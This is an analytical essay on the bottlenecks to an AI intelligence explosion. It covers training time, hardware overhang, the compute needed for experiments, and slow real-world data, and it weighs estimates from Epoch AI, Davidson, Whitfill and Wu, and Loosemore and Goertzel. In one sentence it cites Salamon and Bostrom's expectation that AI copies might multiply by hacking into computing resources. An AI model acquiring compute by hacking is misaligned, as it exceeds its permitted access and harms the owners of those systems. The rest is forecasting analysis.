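The research group Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models, which is one part of the generation time, has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend it reaches nine months around 2027, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than that. Companies chose longer runs because they produced better models, and a project with much faster researchers might prefer shorter ones. But the trend doesn't support the assumption that the wait shrinks by itself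 as AI improves.

Salamon and Bostrom (2011) made a similar assumption in *The Intelligence Explosion*, which cites Shulman and Sandberg's paper for the idea that hardware may be plentiful when the software arrives. They expect a rapid transition partly because people can edit and test AIs "with the speed and precision of editing software". That description fits a program whose author changes a line and runs it again, but a change to how a large model learns may require retraining it, which can take months.

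Shulman and Sandberg relied on serial time to explain forty years of slow progress, so it would be unfair to say they neglected it. A blog post about a talk is also thin evidence of what they overlooked, and Sandberg called the argument "maybe not too deep" and promised to write it up in full. But to support its prediction of a nearly instant explosion, the summary needs to explain why the delays would stop mattering once the researchers are machines, and it doesn't.

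### Whether hardware was scarce or plentiful

Without a hardware overhang, the first powerful AI would be expensive and therefore rare, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) points out.

AI systems that can do a good deal of AI research arrived in the 2020s, when Moravec expected the hardware to arrive. That was decades earlier than the dates of 2060 or 2070 in the arguments Shulman and Sandberg discussed, though the systems run in enormous data centres rather than on the cheap machines Moravec had in mind. The timing therefore supports the view that hardware was the main obstacle.

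Developers have also been using nearly as much computing power as they can afford, as that view predicts. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training had grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest AI data centres were approaching a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes. Companies with plenty of idle chips would have little reason to raise their spending this quickly. The Anthropic staff who said they were limited by ideas and computing power, and no longer by code, described a similar constraint at one company.

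Most of this growth came from spending more money, which the 2010 argument left out. Dividing 5 by 3.5 shows that computing power per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, almost exactly the pace of a doubling every two years. Sandberg expected an explosion on scarce hardware to begin at the pace of Moore's law, but a project that investors are eager to fund can grow much faster than that for some years.

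Epoch AI points out that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so a company with a much better AI could try to buy or rent more. Salamon and Bostrom expected AI populations to expand in this way until another copy would earn less than its computing power cost, or to expand by hacking. But the possible gain is modest compared with the 33,000-fold overhang in the example. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI chips, acquiring all the others would multiply its supply by ten, which is less than two years of growth at the recent rate. It would also have to outbid the companies already using them.

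This slack may not last. Epoch AI expects that the top companies could hold a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on global chip production. Investment is already approaching a trillion dollars a year. A collapse in demand for AI could instead leave many chips idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* treats future demand as much harder to estimate than supply.

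### How many copies a training cluster can run

Hardware was much scarcer for making AI than for running it. Sandberg assumed that if hardware was the last obstacle, running the first human-level AI would take nearly all the computing power its makers could afford. He did not anticipate that training a model would take far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the company still has the chips it used, and can run many copies on them at once.

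Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of copies is roughly

training operations ÷ training seconds ÷ operations per token ÷ tokens per second per copy.

A rough estimate for the largest training run of known size uses these figures:

- **Training operations:** 5 × 10²⁶, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model that the company xAI released in 2025.
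- **Training time:** 150 days, or 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds. This is an assumption, obtained by working back from nine months in 2027 at Epoch AI's growth rate of 1.4 times a year.
- **Operations per token:** 10¹¹, the low end of the assumptions that Fighter's World, in *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, attributes to an earlier calculation by Epoch AI.
- **Tokens per second per copy:** 100. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million tokens in a working month of 160 hours, which comes to this rate.

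The cluster performs about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to run 3.9 million copies that together produce 390 million tokens a second. The copies need no sleep, so in a month they work as many hours as about 18 million full-time employees.

This is probably too high. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token the model learns from, and producing a token takes roughly two. At 10¹¹ operations per token, the model would use 50 billion parameters at a time, and 5 × 10²⁶ operations would train it on 1.7 quadrillion tokens. That is implausibly many, even if the model produced some of them itself while practising tasks, so Grok 4 is probably larger than the calculation assumes. Chips also tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training, because they spend more of their time fetching parameters from memory.

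| Assumption | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.9 million |
| Generation runs at a fifth of the training rate | 770,000 |
| Each token takes ten times as many operations | 390,000 |
| Both | 77,000 |

A separate estimate falls inside this range. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100, a widely used AI chip, replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. According to Fighter's World, 480,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, the Grok 4 cluster is equivalent to 160,000 H100s, which would do the work of about 320,000 experts.

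Estimates for larger stocks of chips vary just as widely, which is a good reason to treat any single figure with caution. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, found that OpenAI had enough hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026, based partly on how many workers' tokens the AI companies' revenue would buy.

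Even 77,000 copies would far outnumber the researchers at any AI company. So capable AI arrived early and on scarce hardware, but a great many copies could still run at once. Shulman and Sandberg's argument did not allow for this combination. So far it has not produced the nearly instant explosion that Sandberg associated with an overhang. In 2026 Anthropic could run very large numbers of copies, and its models improved about twice as fast as before. This is only a partial test, because people still did some of the research.

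The argument also underestimated how fast AI labour could grow on a fixed stock of chips. Ord writes the amount of AI labour as L = CA, where C is computing power and A is how efficiently the AI uses it. If researchers halve the number of operations needed per token, they can run twice as many copies on the same chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. It cites an estimate by Greenblatt that the equivalent of a millionfold increase in computing power might allow a thousand times as many copies, each four times as fast and much more capable. In a software explosion, most of that increase would have to come from better algorithms.

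### Copies and experiments

Chips that are running the copies cannot also run experiments. Suppose a company splits the Grok 4 cluster equally between the two. On the most generous assumptions, half the cluster runs about 1.9 million AI researchers. The other half takes three days to run an experiment at one-hundredth the scale of the original training run, so it can run about 120 a year, or one for every 16,000 researchers. With the least generous figure in the table, it can run one for every 320 researchers.

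With more computing power, researchers can run far more small experiments, which are enough for much useful research. But the size of a worthwhile experiment tends to grow with the size of the best models. Davidson points out that if the computing power for research grows fourfold a year, and experiments near the frontier also require four times as much each year, researchers cannot run any more of those experiments than before. He adds that this holds only if an experiment's usefulness depends entirely on its size relative to a full training run.

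According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a researcher on Google's Gemini models guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme perhaps five times faster. Without more computing power, the value of the extra copies depends on how well they can compensate, for example by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. In the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, a fixed supply of chips for experiments puts a ceiling on effective research effort, however many copies there are.

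## Estimates since 2025: the computing power needed to test ideas

The main dispute about a software intelligence explosion is now whether a fixed supply of chips would hold back research in this way. Writers on the intelligence explosion from 2010 to 2013 barely addressed this question. They wrote a good deal about hardware, but nearly always as something for minds to run on. Chalmers treated it as a way to make the designers faster, and Sandberg, Salamon and Bostrom also treated it as a way to have more of them.

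Of the four limits, the early authors anticipated this one least, though two remarks come closer to describing it. Moravec linked faster machines to better AI programs, which makes hardware an input to research, and Shulman and Sandberg counted slow experiments among the serial bottlenecks. But Sandberg's summary treats slow experiments only as a source of delay, and leaves out how many chips a project would have to reserve for tests once AIs were doing the research.

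The gap is understandable, because someone who expects human-level AI to come from a missing insight has little reason to plan for thousands of chips to test ideas.

### Why researchers have to test ideas

Most of a modern model's abilities come from training. Researchers choose the architecture, training data and training method, but theory gives only rough guidance on which choices work best. To find out whether a change helps, they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Detecting a small improvement may take several pairs of runs, because chance also affects the results.

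Testing ideas would take very little computing power if experiments on small models were always enough. But some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that they help little or not at all in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses the example of mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. In Davidson's made-up numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher with only enough computing power for the smaller run might well drop the idea.

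Researchers have also published many ideas that helped small models but did nothing for large ones or made them worse. Companies therefore test promising changes at several model sizes before risking a full training run on them.

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, called the computing power needed to test ideas a crux of the debate in a guest article for Epoch AI. If the benefits of the most important improvements appear only with a lot of computing power, AIs with a fixed stock of chips will struggle to find them. Critics reply that researchers first found both mixture of experts and the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, in tests that one modern AI chip could run within hours. They argue that a small test is enough if it lets researchers predict the full gain.

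Such predictions can take little computing power. Testing an idea at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations takes about 1.1 × 10²² operations in total, roughly a thousandth of one run at 10²⁵. But researchers then have to trust that the trend across those four sizes still holds at 10²⁵, a thousand times the largest test, and nobody has checked this for a new method.

### How companies divide their computing power

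AI companies spend far more on testing ideas than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development and $1.8 billion on computing power to serve users. The estimate relies on press reports about OpenAI's investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of that year.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they went public. Epoch AI has also estimated Anthropic's spending from press reports, but calls those figures somewhat speculative.

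| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving users | Final training runs as a share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

(The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover a full year ending at the same time as the period shown.)

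The remaining 77% to 90% of R&D computing includes experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never release. These figures are shares of spending. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final training run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. Even so, OpenAI's other research cost about nine times as much as all its final training runs together, enough to pay for repeating them all about nine times, or for about 900 experiments, each a hundredth of their combined size.

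AI companies use the same chips to serve users and to test ideas. By 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though its R&D budget was still growing, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Coding agents used by researchers now also use some of this computing power. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026.

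*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the computing power used for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for training as three separate inputs. A shortage of any of them could weaken the feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms.

### What a thousand times more researchers could do

Economists describe how well one input can make up for another with a standard formula. Applied to AI research, it is

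F = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

F is research output, K is computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight a, between 0 and 1, gives the relative importance of computing power. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits research output.

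Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so a = 0.5. Labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed.

- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2.
- If σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and output is about 32.
- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

The same thousandfold increase in researchers can thus double research output or raise it more than 250-fold. Other increases in labour give these results:

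| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 25,000 | none |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise output only up to a ceiling. In that case ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches a^(1/ρ) times the computing power.

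The rows are close together at ten times the labour and extremely far apart at 100,000 times, so present experience provides little evidence about which row is right. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is nearest to the top rows, but the pace of progress is not the same as research output, and Anthropic's computing power was also growing.

### When progress keeps accelerating

A big rise in research output makes progress faster, but whether progress keeps getting faster also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, measures this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much thinking.

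Eth and Davidson explain r with a small model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers, and the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4½ months. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4½, the doublings take 2 months, 1½ months and just over one month. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

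In this model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, the doublings take equally long and growth is exponential. r is about 0.6 in the example that slows down and about 1.7 in the one that speeds up. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, though software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

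All this assumes that research output grows in step with the number of AI researchers. If experiments limit it, the threshold changes. Take r = 2, so that each doubling of software requires about 1.4 times as much research as the last. There are three cases:

- **Computing power is no obstacle.** Each doubling of software doubles research output, and each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last.
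- **σ = 1 with equal weights.** Research output rises only 1.4-fold, just enough to keep pace, and the doublings take equally long.
- **Research output has reached its ceiling.** More researchers add nothing, and each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last.

An r above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration only when σ is above 1. When σ equals 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. When σ is below 1, acceleration eventually stops unless ideas become so much easier to find that even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, derives these conditions and describes the exception for σ below 1 as fairly implausible.

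### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson draw mainly on work by Epoch AI that measures effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, the median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

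The estimate for algorithms in general was about 4, the ratio of two growth rates. The median rate of improvement on problems with large datasets was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

These estimates mostly cover efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raised them to allow for new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, which gave an r of roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because companies had made the measured progress while their computing power was growing quickly, whereas it would be fixed in a software explosion. Both adjustments are matters of judgement, and they are large enough to decide whether r is above or below 1.

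Whitfill and Epoch AI's Anson Ho later tried a different approach for language models. They estimated that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software became three times as efficient each year. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research spending and is weighted accordingly, these figures give an r of just under 1. With computing power fixed and σ = 1, only labour's one-third weight counts, which reduces the effective r to about 0.3, far too low for an explosion.

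The calculation leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from academic research and from other companies. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, so including them would raise r. But r itself would have to be more than 3 to bring the effective figure back above 1.

### What spending reveals about substitution

Whitfill and Wu's paper contains the first published attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. Their method relies on changes in prices. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, σ determines how much more computing power per researcher a company will use to keep its costs down. It will use twice as much if σ is 1, and the same amount if σ is 0, because it then can't replace researchers with chips at all.

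They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, and wages from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. They priced computing power at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using that year.

The result depends almost entirely on the choice of input. In one specification the input is computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour an excellent substitute for it. In the other, the input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more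 of these large experiments.

The two results differ because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than prices fell. As calculations became cheaper, companies bought so much more computing power that it took up a rising share of their research spending, as one would expect if computing power and researchers are substitutes. Measured by the price of a near-frontier experiment, however, companies were spending a rising share on something that was becoming more expensive, so they probably couldn't replace it with more researchers.

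The second specification has a serious weakness, which Whitfill and Wu point out in a footnote. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is the ratio of the two, so their assumption made it constant. The data therefore can't show how companies respond when that number rises or falls.

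The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's breakdown, in which OpenAI's research outside final training runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. The method uses only changes from year to year, so a wrong ratio doesn't affect the result if the actual ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first specification is better supported but sensitive to details. Restricting it to the years from 2020 lowers σ to 1.49, with so much uncertainty that values below 1 remain possible. Calculating the price of computing power differently gives 0.89, which would make labour and computing power complements. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but that understates the difference, because in their own theory an explosion is plausible when σ is above 1 and implausible when it is below. They advise readers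 to interpret both results with caution.

### Experiments and newer estimates

Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistical analysis of messy historical data would add little, and called for experiments. They suggested giving researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and comparing how much each group discovers. Other experiments could test how reliably algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much progress comes from better data. They acknowledged that only a few organisations could afford to run such experiments at the scale of the largest models.

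Assigning computing budgets at random would test σ most directly. AI agents would make good subjects because a company can start identical copies on the same problem with different numbers of chips.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, have carried out a version of the study of data, which Patel describes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). They compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially. Patel takes this as good news for automation, because machine-learning researchers can do such work without expertise in other fields. The result is less informative about how much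 computing power the work needs. Testing filtering methods on small models may take fairly little computing power, but generating artificial text uses chips too.

Epoch AI has also suggested that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from scaling up a few scale-dependent methods. If so, estimates of r are too high for a world with fixed hardware, because they include gains that came from more computing power rather than from research.

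In his article on such methods, published in late November 2026, Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small. He illustrates it with a company's models from two successive years. The 2025 model took 10²⁵ operations to train and the 2026 model took 3 × 10²⁵. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains a model with the new algorithms on only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, which makes the new ones only 2.5 times as efficient.

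On a logarithmic scale, the one that matters for growth rates, 2.5 is about three-quarters of 3.3, so the correction would lower r by about a quarter. That would matter little if r were 3, but it would reduce an r of 1.3 to almost exactly 1. Davidson says the numbers are invented and asks companies to publish the real ones. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, also argues for releasing such data, most of which only the companies have.

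*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks and covers only the replacement of human labour by AI labour. Better capabilities let AI take over more of the tasks, and better efficiency lets it do more work per chip on those it already performs. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli finds that capabilities probably do, while efficiency is borderline, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. He states that the model does not describe the conditions under which a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion. The 49% is therefore best read as the chance of an explosion if no such shortage prevents it.

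### The case that computing power will be the limit

Sceptics can argue from the rest of the economy, where labour and capital are usually complements. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.7. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that an elasticity this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, reconstructs the argument with the production function. At that elasticity, unlimited numbers of AI researchers could make software progress at most about six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates of the elasticity imply ceilings from 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

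The history of AI doesn't rule out such a ceiling. During the years of rapid software progress, companies had more researchers and far more chips every year, so the record can't show what researchers would have achieved if the number of chips had stayed the same. Once research output reaches the ceiling, progress slows down because good ideas keep getting harder to find.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known sceptic. In 2024 he co-wrote a survey of methods for estimating returns to research. According to Whitfill and Wu, it concluded that returns could be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was imperfect and mixed. His position in late 2026 is much the same. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil doubts that AIs will pack something like ten years of progress into six months. With a fixed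 pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, they would have to use those resources so much better that the loop continued for many orders of magnitude. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that this will happen, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even the lower probability was high enough to justify serious planning.

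Computing power may not be the only bottleneck in research. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), another of Patel's discussions, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, observes that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times as productive. The model's weakest abilities, such as judgement and checking its own work, then limit the pace of research. This bottleneck should ease as models improve, but a shortage of chips would remain and might get worse, because better researchers have more ideas worth testing.

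### The case that AI will need less of it

Davidson's first reply to the economic estimates is that manufacturing studies usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion could change it by many factors of ten. The studies also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies reorganise production to suit the inputs they have, and σ moves closer to 1. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

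More importantly, the studies compare different numbers of workers, not workers of different ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median answer was that progress would be six times as fast. If that guess is even roughly right, better researchers can compensate for a shortage of chips in a way that additional researchers can't.

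A ceiling of six or ten would mean that trillions of the most capable researchers imaginable could not make today's AI software improve more than ten times as fast. Davidson finds this implausible, because such researchers could get more out of the chips they had. They could remove bugs before an experiment started, stop it once the answer was clear, and learn more from each result by comparing it with all the earlier ones. They could also improve the prompts and tools used with a finished model, which takes little training. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

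Experiments also need less computing power as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Companies can also divide the gains between training faster and training better models. In an example from Eth and Davidson's report, a thirtyfold improvement in efficiency lets a company finish a training run in a third of the time and still train a model on the equivalent of ten times as much computing power.

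Whether this removes the limit depends on which experiments researchers need. Better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments researchers can run, because they also make the largest models more capable, which advances the frontier. Davidson replies that such a bottleneck should already have appeared. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before, but algorithmic progress has not slowed down.

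This is a good argument against the literal version of Whitfill and Wu's second result, in which labour can't replace large experiments at all. It is weaker against the milder claim that large experiments matter, because the number of researchers rose in the same period and may have made up for part of the loss. And if scale-dependent methods account for much of the measured progress, the growth of the largest runs helped cause that progress.

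There is some direct evidence that small models can stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI was predicting how a method it already used would perform at a larger size. It is harder to predict which of two unfamiliar methods will be better at that size, because trends that look alike in small models may diverge in larger ones.

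Patel's essay on the automation of AI research gives a different reason to expect ideas rather than chips to be scarce. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, they already had the chips they needed but lacked the idea, and AIs that patiently combine results from neighbouring fields might have found it sooner. Patel compares this with AIs' recent success in mathematics. The comparison works for producing ideas but less well for testing them, because an AI can check a formal proof on an ordinary computer but has to train a model to test a new training method.

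In 2025 Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, defining it as progress in under a year equivalent to increasing training compute at least 100,000-fold. Erdil's estimate of 10–20% overlaps with this range, though it is for a somewhat different event. They disagree about σ, but both treat a shortage of chips as a real obstacle, though not a decisive one.

The value of σ matters most in the later stages. If σ is 0.83, the bottom of Davidson's range, ten times as much labour gives 2.8 times the research output, compared with 3.2 times if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, output rises 20-fold if σ is 0.83 and 316-fold if it is 1. Research could therefore speed up considerably before anyone could tell from its pace whether it was approaching a ceiling.

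## Loosemore and Goertzel: slow experiments and data from the real world

Researchers can test AI software with nothing but chips and time. Many other questions require a laboratory, a patient or a paying customer, and Sandberg drew attention to them in January 2011. At a workshop on intelligence explosions, it had struck him how confident some participants were about the speed of self-improvement. In a message to a mailing list afterwards, he asked what would limit that speed most and suggested seven possibilities:

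- the rate of economic growth
- the availability of investment
- the gathering of empirical information, through experiments or other contact with an environment
- the complexity of software
- the hardware that AI demands, compared with the hardware available
- bandwidth
- delays due to the speed of light

The answer mattered because the participants' disagreement over whether one or several superintelligences would emerge was largely about speed. Sandberg's third item combines slow experiments with data from the real world, and his fifth concerns how quickly anyone could build more machines. He did not mention testing ideas as a separate use of hardware.

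Loosemore and Goertzel replied in March 2011, taking the items one by one. They promised a "clear refutation", which they softened to a "clear counterargument" when the essay was republished in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). The milder wording fits better, since Sandberg had asked a question and had not argued against an explosion.

Several of their answers depend on faster hardware. If an AI found its own software too complex to improve, it could leave the software alone and develop faster chips. If bandwidth inside the system limited the depth of its thought, its clock speed could still rise by several factors of ten first. But when Loosemore and Goertzel need an example of research that might go slowly, they choose an AI trying to move to faster hardware, which would have to set up a laboratory and gather new data. So if slow experiments are a serious obstacle,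 some of their other answers are in trouble too. (The clock speeds of ordinary processors have barely changed since 2011. Chips have become more powerful mainly by doing more operations side by side.)

### The reply on experiments

Loosemore and Goertzel first concede that more intelligence may not speed up every experiment, just as more processors do not speed up every calculation. Some crucial physical experiments may be impossible to replace with shorter ones run in parallel. But they think nobody can tell in advance which experiments these are. For example, an AI studying a step in chip manufacturing might not have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, because clever "micro-experiments" could yield the same information sooner.

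Loosemore and Goertzel expect nanoscale engineering to make many slow processes radically faster. AI would speed up nanotechnology research, and better nanotechnology would speed up AI. They also see nothing in known physics that would limit experiments to anywhere near their present speed.

Their main argument comes from the job market. Research projects are short of able scientists, who are expensive. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run out of scientists and reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments at the same time. If the number of scientists doubled, some of the new ones would surely invent faster methods. Companies do not complain that nature is too slow, so any such limits probably lie "further up the road, out of sight".

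This argument is right about which limit matters today, but the speed of an explosion depends on how far away the next limit is. Suppose a laboratory has ten scientists who each prepare one experiment a week, and equipment that can run twelve a week. The director will complain about a shortage of scientists, not equipment, yet doubling the number of scientists would raise output by only a fifth. The complaint would be the same if the equipment could run 12,000 experiments a week, so nobody could infer the equipment's capacity from it.

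Two limits can also be close together for reasons other than chance. A manager who can fund either another scientist or another instrument will normally choose whichever adds more, and over time this keeps the two roughly in balance. In AI research, for example, once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, staff soon found that ideas and computing power limited them instead, even though AI companies spend large sums on computing for research.

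Employers' complaints are weak evidence because they are mostly about things that somebody could change, such as the number of visas or the quality of universities. Employers have little reason to complain about how slowly cells grow, since lobbying can't change that.

Loosemore and Goertzel have a stronger case for expecting some room to speed up experiments. A laboratory whose work is limited by the speed of its scientists has little reason to pay for faster experiments, so there may be improvements that nobody has bothered to make. The room for improvement varies between fields, and general reasoning about scientists' wages cannot show how much there is.

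A reader in a LessWrong thread about the essay pointed out that the AI would first have to invent micro-experiments and nanotechnology using ordinary experiments. That makes a slow start likely, but progress could still be fast afterwards, since each new method can save time in developing the next. The outcome depends on how far the delays can shrink, as it does with the waits between generations in Chalmers's argument.

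### What they meant by an explosion

Loosemore and Goertzel write 1H for human-level general intelligence. They define an intelligence explosion as a rise from 1H to between 100H and 1,000H, at which point AIs would make discoveries and inventions 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people do now. They were willing to call the rise an explosion even if it took a century. Slow experiments are a weak objection to a rise that long, because fifty two-year experiments could be run one after another in that time.

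They make a stronger claim about a world at 1,000H, where an AI scientist could start with school physics and arrive at relativity within a day. Relativity suits their argument because other physicists had already made the measurements that special relativity explained. General relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, needed new measurements to test it. He completed it in 1915, and astronomers first confirmed its prediction about the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse in 1919, which would not have come sooner if he had thought a thousand times faster.

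Their prospect of 1,000 years of science in one year depends heavily on the bracketed condition about the speed of experiments. Suppose 1,000 years of research at today's pace includes ten years (1%) of unavoidable waiting. If everything else goes a thousand times faster, the research takes about 11 years. If the unavoidable waiting is 10% of the total, it takes about a century. Even a hundredfold speed-up, the bottom of their range, requires such waiting to be less than 1% of the 1,000 years.

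The essay compares an AI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months, and treats this as a fairly minor difference in the underlying processes, though a large one for the public. Going from 1H to about 1,000H takes ten doublings, which is 50 years in the first case and 20 months in the second. This difference matters a lot for Sandberg's question about one superintelligence or many. If a second project follows the same path six months behind, the leader is about 7% more intelligent than its rival in the slow case and eight times as intelligent in the fast case.

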